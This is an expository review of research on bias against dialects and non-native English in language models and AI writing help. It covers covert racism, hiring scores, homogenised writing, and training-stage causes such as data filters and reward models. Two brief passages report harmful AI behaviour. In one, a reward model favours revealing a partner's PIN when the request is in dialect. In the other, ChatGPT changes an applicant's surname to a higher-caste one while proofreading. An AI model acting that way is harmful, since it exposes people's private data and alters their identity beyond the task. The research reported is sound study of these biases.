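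Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the method to text. They gave models tweets in African American English and in standard American English without mentioning race. One prompt quoted the tweet and began, "A person who says" this "tends to be". The researchers then compared the probabilities that the model gave to possible next words. If "lazy" had a probability of 2% after the African American version of a tweet and 1% after the standard version, the model associated laziness more with the first speaker. (These percentages are invented.)

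When the researchers asked GPT-4 explicitly about African Americans, the adjectives it associated with them most strongly were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For people who wrote in African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For GPT-4 alone, the figures were 49.8% and 35.3%. These percentages are a useful measure of prejudice, but they don't predict verdicts, because no real court would decide a case this way.

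Some of the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, but Harvey and colleagues noted that such pairs can differ in how much swearing they contain. Swearing alone might make a writer seem rude, but Hofmann and colleagues also tested single grammatical features, with pairs such as "she be drinking" and "she's usually drinking". All eight features evoked the stereotypes. The study later appeared in Nature as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024).

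This result does not necessarily extend to other varieties. In another experiment with three older families of models, Hofmann and colleagues compared short stories in African American, Appalachian and Indian English with standard versions. The average strength of the stereotypes was 0.029 for African American English, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English. The average for Indian English was not significantly different from zero, though one of the three families showed a significant effect.

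This null result is welcome but narrow, because the researchers looked for stereotypes that white American students held about African Americans in 1933. A model could avoid describing an Indian writer as lazy or ignorant and still rate that person as servile, pompous or hard to understand.

The researchers also tested whether any departure from standard English would have the same effect. They randomly changed letters and words in the standard tweets, and the altered tweets evoked the stereotypes about half as strongly as the African American English versions did (0.048 against 0.097). This weaker effect may come from changes that happened to resemble African American English, such as a missing "is". Learners make some of the same changes, so a model might apply the stereotypes to them too, though more weakly, but the experiment did not test learners' writing.

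### Speakers of German dialects

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found strong prejudice against dialects that have no connection with race in America. They took 350 Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, used GPT-4o to translate them into standard German, and had a native speaker correct the translations. They showed ten models one writer using dialect and another using standard German, and asked which writer each of ten adjectives suited. Half of the adjectives were stereotypes, such as "illiterate", and half were their opposites, such as "scholarly".

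For the trait "uneducated", the bias score adds the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that mean uneducated to the share of the standard writer's adjectives that mean educated, then subtracts 1. If four of each writer's five adjectives fit this stereotype, the score is 4/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means that the model follows the stereotype every time. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated".

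In another task, the models recommended the writers for jobs or homes. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 when choosing between work such as psychiatry and farm labour, which means more than 95% of its choices followed the stereotype.

The design makes such extreme scores easier to reach. The models had to divide the adjectives or jobs between two people, with almost no information about them except how they wrote. Even a slight bias can then decide every choice, whereas an employer's model would normally also have a CV. Encyclopedia articles in Bavarian are also unusual, since people mainly speak these dialects.

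As in the American study, errors alone did not explain the result. For every trait except friendliness, the models showed more bias against dialect than against standard German with random mistakes. Larger models tended to be more biased than smaller ones from the same family, as Hofmann and colleagues had also found for African American English.

The studies found different effects when a prompt names the group. Naming African Americans produced flattering adjectives, but telling a model that someone "writes in" a German dialect usually produced more bias than showing it the dialect. Bui and colleagues point out that developers' safety work focuses on problems such as racism and sexism and largely overlooks dialect. Holtermann was more hopeful in an interview for *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers* (Burke, 2025), saying that developers can tune such biases out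 of a model, which is harder to do with people.

### Job interviews

In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a more realistic task, scoring answers to common job interview questions. They recorded job seekers in India and the United Kingdom, transcribed the answers with software, and removed names and places. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash then scored 99 Indian and 95 British transcripts from 1 to 5.

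GPT-4o and Gemini both rated the Indian candidates significantly lower than the British ones on how hireable they seemed, the impression they made and how well they told a story. Median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the British ones. The British candidates still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability after the researchers accounted for vocabulary, sentence length, readability and expressions of confidence. GPT-4o also rated the Indian candidates lower on self-promotion, but Gemini did not.

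The two groups were poorly matched, though. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 at the researchers' university, while half of the British group were 30 or older and probably had more work experience to describe. The transcription software may have made more errors with Indian accents. The researchers did not compare the models' scores with recruiters' scores for the same answers, so it is unclear whether the British candidates simply gave better interviews. A fairer test would have recruiters in both countries score the transcripts, or have speakers of Indian and British English express the same answers in their own words.

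In one tightly controlled test, the researchers took 50 of the Indian transcripts and changed only the candidate's name, so that it suggested a different gender, caste or region of India. Neither caste nor region significantly affected GPT-4o's scores, and the small effects of gender did not hold up in follow-up comparisons. This is reassuring about prejudice within India, but every name was Indian, so the test can't show whether the same candidates would have scored higher with Western names.

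Another experiment, reported in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), varied how confident answers sounded while keeping their content constant. Models favored the confident answers over the hedged ones, both in their scores and in their hiring decisions. This could hurt candidates who learned that modest or indirect phrasing is polite. It is less clear that hedging hurts Indian candidates in particular, because the share of hedging words such as "maybe" had no significant relationship with the scores in the interviews that Rao and colleagues collected.

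### Higher scores for less common languages

The pattern is almost the reverse when models judge texts in different languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Four were ordinary language models that gave ratings from 1 to 5, and four were reward models, which developers use to score answers during training.

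Answers in Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to get the highest scores, while English, French and Italian were near the bottom. Among the ordinary models, the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages was about half a point. Languages with less text on the web generally got higher scores, especially from the reward models (a rank correlation of −0.81). Two newer models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern.

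The usual test of such judges measures only whether they rank the better of two answers higher, so it does not reveal this problem. A judge can rank answers correctly in every language and still give much higher scores in some languages than in others. One reward model picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% of the time in Ukrainian. But with a single pass mark for all languages, it passed 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

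This leniency depends on the language of the text, not the writer's first language. A judge that scores answers in professionally translated Hindi leniently may still score a Hindi speaker's English harshly, because it compares that writing with an enormous amount of other English.

The finding also weakens the theory that models mark down whatever is unfamiliar. The models tended to give higher scores when they were less certain about a text, although this did not fully explain the differences between languages. If the same held within English, an unusual phrase would not lower a writer's score merely because it was hard to predict. The low ratings for African American English and German dialects fit better with the theory that models have learned to associate those forms with the people who use them.

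## What AI writing help gives and takes from non-native writers

People who expect to be judged for their English can have a language model correct it before anyone else reads it. For a scientist, this may replace asking a colleague for help or paying an editor. But the model may also change "Respected Sir" to "Hello", or turn a description of a religious ritual into a sentence about family and warmth. Researchers have looked for the benefits mostly in published papers and for the losses mostly in experiments, so studies of the two rarely measure the same thing.

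### What it costs to publish in a second language

Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities, all of whom had published at least one paper in English as first author. Their countries differed in both income and English proficiency, which helped separate the disadvantages due to language from those due to having little money. The table covers scientists with only one English paper.

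| | Native speakers | Moderate-proficiency countries (Bolivia, Spain, Ukraine) | Low-proficiency countries (Bangladesh, Japan, Nepal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read a paper | – | 47% | 91% |
| Extra time to write a paper | – | 51% | 30% |
| Have had a paper rejected because of their English | 14.4% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| Reviewers or editors often ask them to improve their English | 3.4% | 42.5% | 42.6% |

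Non-native speakers estimated that they could do the same reading and writing faster in their first language than native speakers did in English, so the extra time they spend in English comes from the language rather than from slower work. For a PhD student, the extra reading time alone could add up to 19 working days a year. The gap in writing time closes later in a career, but the gap in reading time persists, especially for people from countries with low English proficiency.

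Access to help was also unequal. Spanish, Bolivian and Ukrainian scientists tended to ask someone to check their English as a favour, while Japanese scientists tended to pay a professional. Bangladeshi and Nepali scientists did neither for most of their papers, so they may have the most to gain from a cheap chatbot.

These are self-reports, and a scientist may not know whether a paper was rejected because of its English. Amano and colleagues also describe language-related rejection as about 2.5 times as frequent for non-native speakers, but they asked whether people had ever had such a rejection, not how many. But the survey left out anyone who had never published in English, and those people may have had the most difficulty. It also grouped Nigeria with Britain because English is an official language in both, so the results reveal little about how reviewers treat Nigerian English.

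### Who takes up the help

The argument for AI as an equaliser is that if a chatbot can do an editor's work for almost nothing, the people who spent the most on their English should benefit most. This depends first on whether they use it.

*AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) estimated the share of AI-written sentences in more than two million biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024. The share rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking countries. ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, so the starting figures are probably mostly error, and the rises (15.5 and 11.4 percentage points) are more informative than the levels. After the researchers controlled for other differences between papers, the extra rise in non-English-speaking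 countries was about 2 points.

The differences between individual countries were larger. Between 2021–2022 and 2023–2024, the average share rose by 10.2 points in China and 3.5 points in the Netherlands, where people speak much better English. The share also rose more among junior and less-cited scientists, and at lower-ranked institutions. The researchers assigned countries by workplace, so a Korean postdoc in Boston counts towards the United States.

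Scientists whose use of AI rose more published slightly more papers, and the link was stronger in non-English-speaking countries. That fits the equaliser argument, but people with more papers to write also have more reason to use a chatbot.

### Whether scientific prose is becoming more American

Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) examined whether the help brings these scientists' prose closer to that of native speakers. Their paper, *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, covers 5.65 million articles with at least one author in a non-English-speaking country. They began with 65 words and word stems associated with chatbots, such as "delve", and kept those whose use in a scientific field had at least quadrupled between 2021 and 2024. They counted an article as AI-assisted if its title or abstract contained any of the remaining words.

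They then used the language model SciBERT to turn each title and abstract into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text, and compared these with the embeddings of purely American papers from the same field and year. The average similarity was already 0.82 out of a maximum of 1. Relative to 2022, the AI-assisted papers moved closer to the American papers than other papers from non-English-speaking countries did, by 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024.

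A shift of 0.4% is only about 0.003 on this scale, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. But, as the equaliser argument implies, it was largest in papers by single-country teams whose language is distant from English and in lower-impact journals, whose authors may get less editing.

Such a small shift could have other causes. Embeddings reflect a text's subject as well as its style, although Filimonovic and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing papers within the same journal and year. Embeddings can also reflect length. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and compared them using a similar type of model. The average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. Liu and Shu did not test SciBERT or scientific abstracts, but Filimonovic and colleagues did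 not adjust for length, and even a slight change in the length of AI-assisted abstracts might have moved their score by 0.003.

In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) used trained models rather than similarity scores. The models guessed an author's language background from a title and abstract, choosing among eight groups that included American and British English. If scientists are starting to write alike, the guesses should become less accurate. One model correctly classified 72.8% of computational linguistics papers published up to 2015, 65.0% of those from 2016 to 2022, and 63.3% from 2023 to 2025.

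Only the first drop was statistically significant. It came before ChatGPT, when machine translation was improving quickly, so traces of scientists' first languages were apparently fading before chatbots could help. But with just 50 papers per group in each period, the test could easily have missed a modest effect of chatbots. The researchers also inferred authors' backgrounds from names and workplaces.

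In the same study, GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts under instructions that ranged from light proofreading to a full polish. Native speakers of British English lost their distinctive style too. The model identified 56% of the oldest British abstracts as British before the rewriting and only 11% after it. It labelled more of the American abstracts correctly after the rewriting than before.

In recent years, though, European authors have used "a" and "the" less in published papers, moving towards the rate that was once typical of East Asian authors. The trend therefore isn't simply towards native speakers' habits. Utami and Sasano suggest that scientists are converging on a style that language models prefer.

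The equaliser argument depends on journals rejecting fewer papers because of their English, and none of these studies shows that they now do. Chatbots also give limited help. They correct a user's spelling, but Zhou and colleagues found that they tend to mirror thin content and a limited vocabulary.

### Diwali with autocomplete

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) ran the main experiment on what writers lose, reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. About half wrote without AI help. The others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, and could press the tab key to accept them.

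With AI suggestions, the average time per text fell from 278 to 180 seconds for Indians and from 232 to 161 seconds for Americans. The difference between the groups was not significant. The researchers still conclude that Americans gained more, because they wrote more words per second for each suggestion they accepted, since they accepted only 19% of suggestions and Indians accepted 25%.

This measure is unfair to the Indian participants because it divides a person's overall writing speed by the number of suggestions they accepted, and the Americans wrote faster even without AI. The Americans could therefore score higher even if each suggestion saved both groups the same amount of time. The Indians did edit the suggestions in slightly more of their texts (63.5% against 59.4%), which may mean that the suggestions suited them less, or only that they had accepted more of them.

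There is better evidence that the texts became more alike. The researchers trained a simple classifier on embeddings of the texts to tell Indian writers from American ones. Its accuracy was 90.6% for texts written without AI and 83.5% for texts written with it. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Labeling every email Indian would have scored 55%, because 36 of the 65 people who wrote with AI were Indian. The suggestions had therefore removed most of what the classifier could use in the emails, although the email figures rest on only one email per person.

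Similarity alone couldn't show which group's writing had changed, so the researchers compared AI-assisted Indians' texts with unassisted Americans' texts, and AI-assisted Americans' texts with unassisted Indians' texts. AI brought the Indians' writing closer to the Americans' natural style more than it did the reverse, but both effects were small. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the result, because a grammar checker found no significant drop in the Indians' errors.

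In these examples, the essays written with AI are less specific. One Indian who wrote without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family at Diwali, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, writing with AI, mentioned lamps and fireworks, but the model supplied phrases about "joyous celebrations", happiness and warmth. An unassisted essay on biryani specified the Malabar style, nutmeg, and a date chutney, while an assisted one praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". Different people wrote these essays, so the writers who used AI might not have mentioned Laxmi or dates without it either.

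GPT-4o always suggested Christmas first for a festival and either pizza or sushi first for a food. Most people ignored these suggestions. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote alone chose Christmas, as did five of the 36 who had AI, which is nearly the same share. Sushi appeared in three of the Indians' AI-assisted essays and in none of the others. In this experiment, the model had a clearer effect on how people described their favourites than on which ones they chose.

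### The same effect in Japanese

A larger experiment suggests that the direction of the change depends on the model's default style, and that Western writers can lose their style too. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write emails to a supervisor, each in their own language, to ask a favour, disagree or refuse a task. They wrote one email alone, one with a direct AI draft available, and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft available.

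The researchers counted apologies, polite request forms and other signs of indirectness. Without AI, the Japanese writers used more of these than the Americans. With the direct AI draft, the Japanese writers used 3.7 fewer per 100 words than when they wrote alone, while the indirect draft hardly changed their style. The Americans used 4.9 more per 100 words with the indirect draft, and the direct one barely affected them.

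These results were to be expected. On average, between 87% and 95% of the words in the finished emails came from the draft, so a draft unlike the writer's usual style was bound to produce a larger change. The researchers had also picked drafts with the greatest possible contrast. The experiment does show that people who ask for a draft leave most of it as it is, even when they are writing to their boss and would have put things differently. However, the analysis excluded people who did not request both drafts, who made up 36% of the Americans but only 3% of the Japanese. Some of the excluded Americans said they preferred to write in their own words.

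Sakai and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all wrote less direct drafts when prompted in Japanese than in English. A manager in Osaka who prompts in English for an email will therefore probably get a blunter draft than one who prompts in Japanese.

### Correcting without rewriting

Autocomplete and ready-made drafts add new content. Writers who only want corrections may keep more of their own style, depending on how extensive the editing is. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) edited 450 essays to different degrees. The essays were by English learners with nine different first languages among them. GPT-4o then tried to identify each writer's first language. The last column shows what happened to part of a Hindi speaker's sentence.

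| Editing | First language identified | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | "searches the way how to learn english" |
| Minimal corrections by a human expert | 85.1% | "searches for the way to learn English" |
| Minimal corrections by specialised software | 84.2% | "searches for the way to learn English" |
| GPT-4o-mini, told to correct the grammar | 64.9% | "searches for ways to learn English" |
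| GPT-4o-mini, told to rewrite but keep meaning and tone | 28.7% | "seeks ways to improve their skills" |

Software can therefore correct a learner's English while leaving most traces of the first language. A general chatbot changes more, even when asked only to correct grammar. In the Hindi speaker's essay, the corrections kept the repeated phrase "As we know", but the full rewrite used it less. The rewrite also changed the meaning slightly, because its phrase "their skills" could refer to any skills.

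This measures style indirectly. Some of the features a model uses to identify a Hindi speaker may be awkward phrases that the writer would gladly lose.

A better measure for established varieties would be whether a model keeps expressions speakers use on purpose. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, had five small open models rewrite emails, social media posts and news articles in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. When told to make the texts more professional and grammatically correct, the models removed 71.5% of the politeness expressions on the researchers' list, such as "kindly" and "Respected Sir". They removed 56.3% of the distinctive grammar and 37.1% of the distinctive vocabulary. This fits the concern that formal conventions are especially vulnerable. The models often replaced "kindly" with "please", even though "kindly" is not a grammatical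 mistake.

Asking the models to preserve "cultural voice" and regional expressions reduced the losses by 29%, so most remained. The paper also reports an overall erasure rate of only 10.3%, which is hard to reconcile with the figures above. That average probably includes texts with nothing to erase, because the 1,490 texts contained only 624 of the listed expressions. No speakers of these varieties judged the results. The models were also much weaker than the leading chatbots, so the study can't show how well the leading chatbots follow the same request.

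Proofreading can even change facts about the writer. Burke recounts a case that MIT Technology Review reported in October 2025, in which a job applicant in India asked ChatGPT to proofread the English in an application. ChatGPT also changed the applicant's surname, which wasn't a language error, to one that signalled a higher caste (the inherited social rank that many Indian surnames indicate). This is a single report, so it doesn't show how often such changes happen.

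### Wider access, narrower English

The two sides of this debate often compare AI help with different alternatives. Journals demanded standard English long before chatbots, and scientists with enough money could hire an editor. Compared with that system, a chatbot gives an ecologist in Kathmandu the editing help that colleagues in Tokyo already had. The loss looks much larger next to a system where reviewers accept any English they can understand, because the ecologist would not need to sound American.

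How much a writer loses also depends on the kind of text. Readers of a biomedical abstract mainly want the result, and few writers will mind if AI changes an unusual preposition. But when someone writes an essay about Diwali, autocomplete tends to leave out details that may be their reason for writing it.

Choices that help individual writers can also leave everyone worse off. As long as reviewers penalise unfamiliar English, a Japanese scientist benefits from removing traces of Japanese from a paper. But if most Japanese scientists do so, reviewers will see fewer papers with those traces and may become less tolerant of the ones that remain. Sakai and colleagues similarly predict that people who keep receiving AI-written emails may come to expect that style from everyone. There is no direct evidence yet for either effect.

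Reviewers could also react in the opposite way. Good English used to be a sign of a careful author, but it is a weaker sign when anyone can get it from a chatbot. Filimonovic and colleagues cite a study of preprints by Kusumegi and colleagues in which the usual link between complex language and success in peer review reversed for papers written with AI. If reviewers stop trusting polished prose, non-native scientists may gain fluent English just as it becomes less useful. It would then help them more if journals told reviewers to judge the science separately from the language, as Filimonovic and colleagues also suggest.

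## Where in training the preference for one English arises

When a chatbot replaces "kindly" with "please", it applies a preference it picked up in training. Developers collect and filter web text, train a model to predict it, show the model examples of good answers, and then adjust it towards answers that people prefer. Any of these stages can give one kind of English an advantage. Companies such as OpenAI publish little about how they carry out these stages, so most of the evidence comes from smaller models that anyone can inspect.

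### Web text and the filters that select it

Nayeem and Rafiei looked for 1,813 pairs of American and British forms in six collections of training text. The American share of the spellings they matched ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of books. They chose British English for the comparison partly because schools, courts and newspapers in countries such as India and Nigeria follow British conventions. The counts don't show how much Indian or Nigerian English the collections contain, which is harder to measure. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), human annotators found that software had labelled many texts in other varieties as African American English.

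Developers then discard pages they consider poor. One common method is to train a classifier on Wikipedia articles, books or other approved text, and keep the web pages that most resemble it. Other filters apply simple rules about length and repetition, or try to remove pages that aren't in English.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites, using each site's "about" page to work out where its owner was based. Simple rule-based filtering removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia, 30% from Southern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Such filters sometimes mistook English text full of foreign names for another language, and they gave lower English scores to pages that included a Chinese translation. Pages from Asia had the lowest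 English scores even after the researchers controlled for topic.

However, a page from India is not necessarily in Indian English, and the quality classifiers responded more to a page's topic than to its region. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) comes closer to testing the effect of prestige. According to Lucy and colleagues, it found that GPT-3's quality filter favoured high-school newspapers from wealthier, more educated and urban areas.

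American English dominates even without such classifiers. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists RefinedWeb and Dolma among the collections whose developers used no quality filter, yet American spellings made up 77% of the matches in both.

Web text may also be a source of prejudice. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports on ten models from several parts of the world. Nine had more negative associations with speakers of African American English as neighbours, and all ten had more negative associations with these speakers as roommates. The paper suggests that the cause is web text rather than any one country's training methods. That is plausible, but developers also reuse one another's data and software at later stages of training, which could also explain why the models are similar.

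### Learning to predict the text

Models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer, the software that splits the text, might keep "building" whole but cut "buildin'" into three pieces. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that tweets in African American English needed about 0.07 more tokens per word than their standard versions. Most tokenizers also split British forms into more pieces than American ones.

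Token counts don't reliably predict which users get worse service. Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer tokens than standard English in Yang's test, but Amazon's shopping assistant gave more wrong answers to questions in both dialects. Yang also made nine small models read problems one character at a time, which bypasses the usual splitting. The accuracy gap between standard and African American English widened for five models and narrowed for four. The tokenizer is therefore not the main cause of worse service when someone uses a model, but it may have affected what the model learned in training.

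Models predict some kinds of English less well than others. For nine models that had not had chat training, perplexity was about 75% higher on problems in African American English than on the same problems in standard English (reported in the paper as a difference of 0.56 in the logarithm of perplexity). Nayeem and Rafiei compared sentences that differed only in one American or British form and had the same number of tokens. All ten models they tested predicted the British version less well. For five model families, they compared an early version with a fully trained one, and the gap was larger in the later version every time. Later training therefore seems to strengthen an existing preference, although neither study trained models under controlled conditions to confirm this.

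Yang also calculated how training on each text would change a model. The changes from two versions of the same problem, one in standard English and one in African American English, had a similarity of 0.35, where 1 means identical. Two unrelated problems in standard English scored 0.57. But deleting 15% of the characters in a standard text lowered the score almost as much, to 0.36, so the method may mainly detect unfamiliar spelling.

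### Examples of good answers

A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question instead of answering it. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train it on requests paired with good answers, and it learns to write in the English of those answers. Paid workers wrote many of the early examples. Developers of open models often use answers from ChatGPT or GPT-4 instead, which can pass on those models' habits. Nayeem and Rafiei examined 21 public datasets used in this and later stages of training, and American forms outnumbered British ones in all of them.

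In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared models before and after each training stage. They used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word without using forbidden words, and the other guesses it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. A model read each transcript up to the correct guess and had to name the word.

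Before fine-tuning, Mistral named about 8% of the words, whichever variety of English the players spoke. The table shows how many percentage points it gained from fine-tuning on each of two sets of examples.

| Model after fine-tuning | American | Nigerian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

The training before preference tuning improved results for every group, but most for Americans. Across the models tested, the gap between varieties of English grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Preference tuning had much smaller effects. It significantly improved one model's results on the American transcripts and did not significantly change the other's for any group.

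This is weak evidence that the bias comes from the examples, because the starting scores were so low that a gap could hardly have appeared earlier. Mistral may already have been better at interpreting American conversations, with the difference becoming visible only once it had learned the task. The perplexity results support this reading, since they show a preference for standard American English before any fine-tuning. The three groups also played separate games, so their clues may have differed in more than dialect.

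About 13% of the examples used to train a model called Tülu were not in English, although its developers had intended to build an English assistant. Ryan and colleagues found that its reading comprehension improved in all nine languages tested. A modest number of examples in Indian or Nigerian English might likewise narrow the gap between varieties, but they did not test this.

### Reward models

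In preference tuning, raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers often train a reward model on these choices, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters favour standard English, or nearly all the answers are written in it, the reward model may learn to favour it.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer. The researchers used software to rewrite the requests and answers in African American English. All 17 models picked the better answer less often in the rewritten versions, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred an answer that gave a PIN when the request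 was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Amazon's assistant had also failed on questions with a missing "is".

The reward models also scored answers in standard English higher than answers in dialect, even when the request was in dialect. A chatbot tuned on such scores would learn to answer everyone in standard English. Some speakers of African American English prefer standard replies from a chatbot, so this is not always harmful.

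The results were much less clear for 2,365 pairs of texts people had written. Six reward models significantly preferred the standard versions, nine preferred the African American English ones, and two showed no significant difference. Many of these texts were tweets, which the models had to score without any request, an unusual task for them. But the rewriting software may also have produced odd English. Speakers rated one of its components' output on social media posts only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. It is therefore uncertain how strongly reward models penalise the dialect as people write it.

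Yang also tested ten reward models, but changed only the English of the question, not the answer. Eight gave significantly different scores, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the subject. On average, scores were higher with standard English for programming problems and with African American English for logic and planning. Reward scores may therefore depend more on the English of an answer than on the English of a request.

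These studies provide almost no evidence on formal Indian or Kenyan English, or on learners' English. Yang included Indian and Singaporean English in one test, but only as isolated words and word fragments used as answers to a question about "the greatest thing ever".

A bias in a reward model doesn't always reach the chatbot tuned with it. Ryan and colleagues found that one reward model ranked countries much as Americans do in opinion polls, but the chatbot tuned with it did not adopt those rankings. They think this is because the tuning data rarely asked for opinions about countries. A bias about language has more chances to reach the chatbot, because every answer is written in some kind of English.

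### The case of "delve"

"Delve" is the best-known example of a word that ChatGPT may have learned from its raters. Juzek and Ward (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 9,953 scientific abstracts from summaries of real ones for *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* The table compares how often three words occur per million words in those abstracts, in abstracts by a later model, and in other collections of text.

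| Word | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | PubMed (medical abstracts) | arXiv (other scientific abstracts) | Mostly news | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183 | 23 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| intricate | 163 | 316 | 6.2 | 17.9 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| underscores | 60 | 1,049 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Web text alone is unlikely to explain this, since GPT-3.5 used "delves" more than 50 times as often as any of these collections. In April 2024, the Guardian journalist Alex Hern suggested that the word came from workers in Africa. The theory has four parts:

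1. "Delve" and similar words are more common in the formal English of countries such as Nigeria or Kenya.
2. People in those countries rated ChatGPT's answers.
3. They preferred answers with these words because of the English they had learned.
4. Preference tuning turned those choices into a habit.

Juzek and Ward searched a collection of world Englishes and found no sign that words like "delve" were especially common in any one variety. But the collection has only about a million words for most varieties. In news text, all forms of "delve" together occur about four times per million words. If Nigerians used them twice as often, a million words would contain about eight, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Olang' remembers Kenyan teachers rewarding elaborate vocabulary, which makes it plausible that "delve" was common there but doesn't show that it was.

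OpenAI has not said where the people who rated ChatGPT's answers worked. Those who rated answers for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, were mostly in the United States and Southeast Asia, according to Ryan and colleagues. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers to make ChatGPT less toxic, but labelling toxic text is a different job from choosing the better of two answers. *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce*, by Wangari and Vaidyanathan, describes a large outsourced workforce across 39 African countries and the secrecy of the firms that employ it, but does not show who rated ChatGPT's answers.

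Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Participants chose between two abstracts on the same subject, one of which had more of the words that a chatbot overuses. They preferred that version 52.4% of the time, a small but statistically significant difference. The study had no American or British raters for comparison, so the preference may be common everywhere. Juzek and Ward also excluded every abstract that contained "delve", because the word was already notorious.

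In an earlier study, 201 people in India tended to reject abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence. This is weak evidence against the theory that raters' preferences led ChatGPT to use the word, because by 2024 many people associated it with ChatGPT. The raters who helped train the original model could not have had that association.

Preference tuning is the best-supported part of the theory. Juzek and Ward had two versions of Meta's Llama model continue the same medical abstracts. One had only learned to predict text, while the other had also been through fine-tuning on example answers and preference tuning. The second version used the adjective "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the first, and the verb "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. The researchers consider preference tuning the most likely cause, but the comparison can't separate its effect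 from that of fine-tuning.

### How a slight preference can grow

If raters choose the wordier version only 52.4% of the time, it may seem odd that a model would learn to use such words so often. The mathematics of preference tuning helps to explain it. In the usual model of raters' choices, answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, and the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

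A preference of 52.4% corresponds to a score difference of about 0.096. In theory, preference tuning then changes how often the model writes each answer:

new odds of A against B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

The number β controls how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour, and developers often set it at about 0.1. At that value, training multiplies the odds of the wordier version by e^0.96, or about 2.6. A model that used to write the two versions equally often would now write the wordier one 72% of the time.

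This calculation simplifies real training. It shows how a preference that no individual rater would notice can change a model's vocabulary, but it falls far short of explaining an eightyfold rise in "nuanced".

Juzek and Ward offer two explanations that don't depend on region. Raters tend to be young, and most of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Raters in a hurry may also treat impressive words as a sign of quality, especially in texts on unfamiliar subjects. The words that models overuse have also changed quickly. GPT-4o-mini used "delves" far less than GPT-3.5 did, but "underscores" about 17 times as often. That change is hard to attribute to Nigerian English unless OpenAI also changed its raters or how it used their choices.

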